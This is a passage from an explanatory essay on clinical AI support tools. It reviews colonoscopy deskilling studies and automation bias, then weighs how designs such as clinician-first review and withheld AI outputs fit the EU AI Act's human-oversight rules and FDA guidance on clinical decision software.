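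A Norwegian trial the following year found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using an AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

| Endoscopists | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
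|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did clearly better or worse after the AI's removal than before it. The experienced endoscopists' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This interval is consistent with a modest loss, but not with one as large as the 0.69 that Budzyń and colleagues estimated. In the inexperienced group, ordinary learning could have hidden a loss, because about a year and a half passed between the first and last phases.

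Pedersen and colleagues point to a design difference that may reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Unaided detection may drop while doctors alternate between working with and without the AI, then recover once they stop using it. This is only a hypothesis, and the studies used different AIs and different measures. But it matters for selective withholding, which puts clinicians in the Polish doctors' position, with help in some cases and none in others. An auditor also tends to hide the recommendation in difficult cases, so the clinician would have no help when she most needs to search carefully.

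In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) treat the problem as organizational. They argue that doctors who can rely on a tool naturally shift their attention to other parts of the job, and that this becomes unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills they need when the tool fails. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without the AI, and scheduling regular practice without it. In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov also recommend AI-free sessions for trainees, so that they learn to look for polyps and not just for the AI's markings.

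Those sessions would reveal more if the AI ran silently during them. In the Polish trial, the software was completely off on AI-free days, so there is no record of what it would have marked. With stored outputs, the centers could have seen whether endoscopists were missing the polyps the AI usually points out or searching less carefully in general.

A session without the AI can also measure how well a radiologist performs alone, which her first judgment in the clinician-first order may understate. If she knows that the AI's answer is coming, she may search less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected help from an AI. To measure her unaided performance, the hospital therefore needs some cases in which she knows that no answer will follow.

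### What the rules ask

The EU's AI Act classes most diagnostic AI as high-risk. *Taylor Wessing's Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that this classification applies to medical devices that need an outside body's assessment, as the vast majority of AI-enabled devices do. Article 14 of the act requires that people be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which Article 14 mentions by name.

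EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists the AI Act as in force, but these duties don't yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, amended the act to postpone them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they will apply to AI embedded in medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. They could still change before then, because Taylor Wessing describes a proposed revision of the EU's medical device law under which the AI Act would apply to these devices only to a limited extent.

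Article 14 doesn't specify whether the clinician should see the AI's output before or after forming her own view. She can override the AI in either case, but forming her view first fits the article's purpose better because it also shows whether she overrides the AI when she should. Being aware of automation bias is weak protection by itself. The skin pathologists who said that earlier diagnoses didn't influence them followed those diagnoses about as much as everyone else.

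A clinician who never sees an output can't interpret or reverse it, so withholding raises the question of who the overseer is. A hospital could assign oversight to someone else, who would read the log of hidden outputs and have the authority to stop the system. In the hybrid confirmation tree, the tiebreaker can at least outvote the AI. A fixed rule that acts on the AI's answer, with nobody able to reverse the result, would be the hardest design to reconcile with Article 14.

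The act also requires hospitals to keep a high-risk system's automatically generated logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for screening, where a missed cancer may not appear until the next round a year or more later. The logs may also omit the clinician's first judgment if she enters it in different software.

The FDA's guidance is narrower and isn't binding. It covers only the exemption from device regulation, which the radiology tools can't use. For other software, the current version, which the FDA (2026) issued on 29 January, describes what clinicians need in order to review the basis of a recommendation for themselves:

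- the software's purpose and the patients it is meant for
- the information it needs about each patient
- a plain-language account of how its makers developed and tested it, including the data they used
- the relevant facts about the particular patient, including any missing or unexpected data

Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for such a review. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble might be exempt from regulation, but one that predicts an event within the next 24 hours would not. Covington notes that the FDA still hasn't explained what counts as "time-critical".

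The clinician-first order goes further than this guidance asks, and is consistent with it as long as the software provides the supporting information along with the recommendation.

Selective withholding is harder to reconcile with the FDA's guidance. The FDA's description of automation bias includes failing to act because no prompt appeared, and hidden recommendations can encourage that mistake. Unlike a blank screen, a message that the software has withheld its answer because a test result is missing would be in the spirit of the guidance.

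A system that uses full withholding with a fixed rule would probably count as a device, because exempt software must not replace or direct the clinician's judgment. Silent running is harder to classify, because the exemption covers software that supports health professionals or gives them recommendations, and a silent AI does neither.

The guidance also relies on explanations, which haven't worked well in experiments. The GPs who read how researchers had built and tested the cancer calculator used its advice much as the GPs who didn't, and heatmaps barely protected hospital clinicians from a biased model. A developer can meet the FDA's criterion by making the right information available, whether or not it helps clinicians catch more errors.
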